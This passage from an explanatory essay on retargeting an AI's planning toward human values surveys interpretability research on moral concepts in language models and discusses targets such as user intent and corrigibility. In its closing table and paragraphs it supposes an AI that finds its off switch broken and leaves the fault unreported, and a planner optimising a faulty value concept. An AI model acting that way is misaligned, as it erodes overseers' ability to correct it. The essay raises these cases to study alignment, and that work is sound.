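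The commenter who doubted that a simple edit could keep a person on one mathematics problem for decades also thought that "retarget the search to human values" made no sense, because a mind's values are spread through all its parts. In a more extreme example, the commenter imagined editing a person to prove a famous conjecture, print the proof on every planet in the galaxy, and then destroy all intelligent life, including themselves. This goal is far simpler than human values, yet no small edit seems able to produce it. Making number theory feel rewarding might create an enthusiast, but not someone who would carry out the rest of the plan. Implanting false memories of a solemn promise to do all this would work on very few people, if any.

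The defence began by observing that people can imagine having a quite different goal and make plans for it that aren't much worse than their usual ones. General problem-solvers also redirect themselves whenever they turn to a subproblem, as the route finder does. An edit might use whatever mechanism does this redirecting. After a few hours' thought, the critic became somewhat more optimistic about long-term redirection towards well-defined research problems, provided that about a tenth of the person's full effort was acceptable. Redirection towards human values still seemed much harder, because the edit would have to keep working however the mind developed afterwards.

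The defence is convincing about planning over short periods, but it concerns how a planner searches for plans, not whether its goal is the right one. A planner that can easily pursue any goal can just as easily pursue a faulty concept of human values. The critic's argument is also about the values that drive a mind, whereas a concept located inside an AI would be part of its description of other people. That description could be compact even if the values themselves are not, much as a biographer can summarise a person, but it may leave out the details that would decide an unusual case.

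### A concept only as precise as training required

Another objection to retargeting is that a system represents things only as precisely as its training required. An 18th-century altruist wondering whether to eat meat might ask you whether animals have souls. "Soul" was precise enough for the altruist's daily life, but it doesn't identify what matters here, which might be the ability to suffer or some other basis for moral status. You could explain all this, or simply answer yes or no to the question the altruist should have asked.

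An AI's concept of human values could be vague in the same way. Suppose two senses of "flourishing" predict different words in only one text in a million, and telling them apart reduces prediction error there by one bit. The average reduction is a millionth of a bit per text, so training provides almost no pressure to separate the two senses. But a planner searching for the most flourishing may consider only cases where they disagree. The AI would do the right things at first, but as it learned finer distinctions, the vague concept could develop in one of several ways. A perfect definition from the researchers wouldn't prevent this, because retargeting can use only the concepts the AI already has.

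A proposed remedy is to include the target in the reward throughout training, so that the AI has a reason to represent it more precisely as it becomes more capable. But that requires specifying the target well from the start, and training on a poor specification is risky.

Disagreement between probes trained on different samples of the same labels can reveal vagueness, even without right answers to check against. The vagueness may be in the model's concept of human values or in people's own.

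Copying people's current concepts precisely could also be a mistake. In one thought experiment, ants have humans whose goals are based on the ants' own concepts, such as building bridges and defending the colony. These humans serve the ants well by the ants' standards, but they never get to study the world scientifically, because no ant could have asked for that.

### Moral concepts in real models

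Several groups have located moral concepts in language models, and some tested them on text from a different source. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) uses a psychological theory that sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The researchers built a direction for each concern from about 200 short scenarios, then used the directions to score Reddit posts that people had labelled. All 35 directions, five in each of seven base models, separated posts about their own concern from other posts, but this means only that the AUROC exceeded 0.55 at the best layer, where 0.5 is chance. Steering along the directions shifted the models' answers to a moral questionnaire in proportion to the steering strength in 68 of 70 cases, and also changed answers about other values and politics. The test used only posts with a single,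 confident label, so it left out those on which people were unsure.

Researchers can test a model's concepts of values without judging any new case by checking whether the concepts relate to one another as human values do. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz arranged basic values in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite. *Steering Geometry* (2026) reports that the directions for values in language models reproduce this pattern, but *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation* (2025) found that some opposed values, such as security and self-direction, had similar directions. Even a perfect circle would show only that the concepts are related correctly, not that each applies to the right cases. A value may also have more than one direction, since *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) extracted separate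 ones for the values a model expresses by itself and those it expresses when a prompt asks for them.

The most careful test of what a "moral" component responds to is in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026). The researchers wrote pairs of phrases that differ in a few words. Some pairs differed morally, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. Others differed in prudence, manners, taste or the quality of evidence, and some merely described better and worse things. Five people who didn't know the study's purpose rated the pairs.

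In each of 14 models, the researchers had already found the ten attention heads (components that carry information from earlier words to later ones) that most affected moral answers. On the new pairs, these heads were not specific to moral judgment. They accounted for about the same share of the effect whether the issue was moral or some other norm, with a ratio of 1.00 when the prompt contained the word "morally" and 0.90 when it didn't. They also mattered about as much for phrases in which something good or bad simply happened to a person. The heads are still important for moral judgment. On 400 scenarios from ETHICS, an existing collection of moral judgments, removing them erased 37% to 39% of the difference between the models' responses to acceptable and unacceptable conduct, while removing random heads erased 1% to 3%.

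SAE features did worse. In one small model, Liga and colleagues selected 91 features that separated moral prompts from neutral ones, then swapped the last words of the prompts. The table shows the features' average activation.

| Subject of the prompt | Ends in a neutral word such as "typically" | Ends in "morally" |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | 0.007 | 0.150 |
| Neutral | 0.001 | 0.096 |

The features mostly detected the word "morally", but the models did represent which kind of norm was involved. When asked which kind of norm a phrase involved, they favoured the raters' answer 81% to 92% of the time. In seven of eight models, removing or exchanging the direction that carried this information weakened moral verdicts by 2% to 11%.

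Probes for ethical theories have similar problems. Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026), in *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, trained probes on the parts of ETHICS that concern duties, consequences, character, fairness and everyday morality. A probe for duties was right 67% of the time on questions of character, and a probe for everyday morality was right only 51% of the time on questions of fairness. The probes' confidence stayed high even when they failed. In later checks, rewording a scenario often changed a probe's output, and steering along the probes' directions changed whether the model preferred option A or B without making its answers more ethical. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) tested a probe that distinguishes rule-based questions from questions about consequences. On rewritten questions, the probe scored 0.594, while looking for keywords scored 0.750.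 Probes also may not transfer between models. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026), probes for ethical theories moved between Llama and Qwen models predicted no better than the average for the new model.

Xu and colleagues also tried something that could help with unsettled cases. They compared the probability p_d from the duty probe with p_u from the consequences probe, and defined

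conflict = |p_d − p_u| × min(c_d, c_u), where c = 2|p − 0.5|.

With p_d = 0.9 and p_u = 0.2, the conflict score is the gap between the two probes (0.7) times the second probe's confidence (0.6), or 0.42. If the second probe is unsure, at 0.45, the score falls to 0.045. When asked ten times, models gave more varied answers to scenarios with higher conflict scores, with correlations of 0.29 to 0.36 in three models. Conflict therefore explains at most about 13% of the variation, and hard or confusing scenarios might cause both the conflict and the varied answers. The score also doesn't measure whether *people* would disagree.

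Dilemmas are a more direct way to study unsettled cases. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained probes on 15 kinds of dilemma, such as care against authority. On average, the directions of the two concerns involved accounted for only about 12% of a dilemma's direction. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the model represents the tension itself and not "a pre-resolved judgment". But the probes can't rule out such a judgment, because they learned only to tell dilemmas from neutral sentences. The test sets also had only about four examples per dilemma.

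Most of this evidence comes from cases where most people agree. Liga and colleagues kept a pair only if at least four of the five raters agreed on which version was better. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) found that models' judgments of real dilemmas match people's closely when people largely agree. A concept could pass every such test and still be arbitrary where people disagree. To test for this, researchers would need to keep the disputed cases, record how opinions are distributed before and after reflection, and check whether the concept score changes in the same way.

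### Targets that may be easier to check

Some researchers would aim an AI at something simpler than human values. "Want what this person wants" is a short instruction even if the person's wishes are complicated, because it leaves the AI to work out the details. These simpler targets also need testing, because each has similar concepts that match it in ordinary situations but differ from it in others.

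| Target | Near miss | A case that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| What the user intends | What the user's past choices seem to favour | The user had overlooked a better option, which is now in plain view |
| What a person would do | What people say they would do | The thousandth repetition of a tedious safety check |
| Accepting correction | Not resisting when someone presses the off switch | The AI finds that the switch is broken, and nobody else knows |
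| At least one living human | At least one featherless biped | A plucked chicken |

The last target is deliberately modest. If an AI had no concept of "human", its designers would have to build one from its other concepts, and however many exceptions they added, more could still be needed.

*Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Ho and colleagues, 2024) shows how the near miss arises for user intention. Alice prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant, but the bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through a building. The building is unlocked, but she doesn't realise this, so she buys her coffee at the restaurant. An observer who assumes that she knows the way in will conclude that she prefers fast food. The mistake shows up in a town where both shops are on an open street, because Alice will go to the bakery there.

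Rane and colleagues put a bound on how much worse an AI can do if it ignores the person's own picture of the situation:

loss ≤ γRD / (1 − γ)².

R is the largest reward, D measures how far the person's picture differs from reality, and γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before it. The factor γ/(1 − γ)² is 90 when γ = 0.9 and 9,900 when γ = 0.99, so small misunderstandings can matter far more over long horizons. In simulated mazes, a program that inferred only preferences was confident but wrong in the hard case, while one that also inferred what the walker had noticed got it right. Of 100 people who saw the same routes, 70% recognised the walker's real preference in that case.

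Researchers can often check a user's intention by asking. But in an unfamiliar situation, the user may not have an intention yet, and how an AI words the question can help create one.

Corrigibility, or accepting correction, has two possible advantages. If someone finds a good mathematical account of it, the account may be simple, which would make it easier to confirm that researchers have located the right concept. Supporters also argue that a sufficiently corrigible system would help people make it more corrigible, so tests might only have to show that its concept was close to the right one. Sceptics reply that the system will pursue whatever target it has, so designers still need to specify that target quite precisely. The proponent of making corrigibility an AI's only goal has noted that the proposal has led to almost no experiments.

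The broken switch is a useful test because its answer is clear. A corrigible system would report the fault, while one that merely doesn't resist might leave it alone. Researchers could write many such cases and score a located concept on them much as they score truth probes. The answer is less clear in other cases, such as when an AI's owner and its operator give opposite corrections, because "accept correction" doesn't determine whom the AI should obey.
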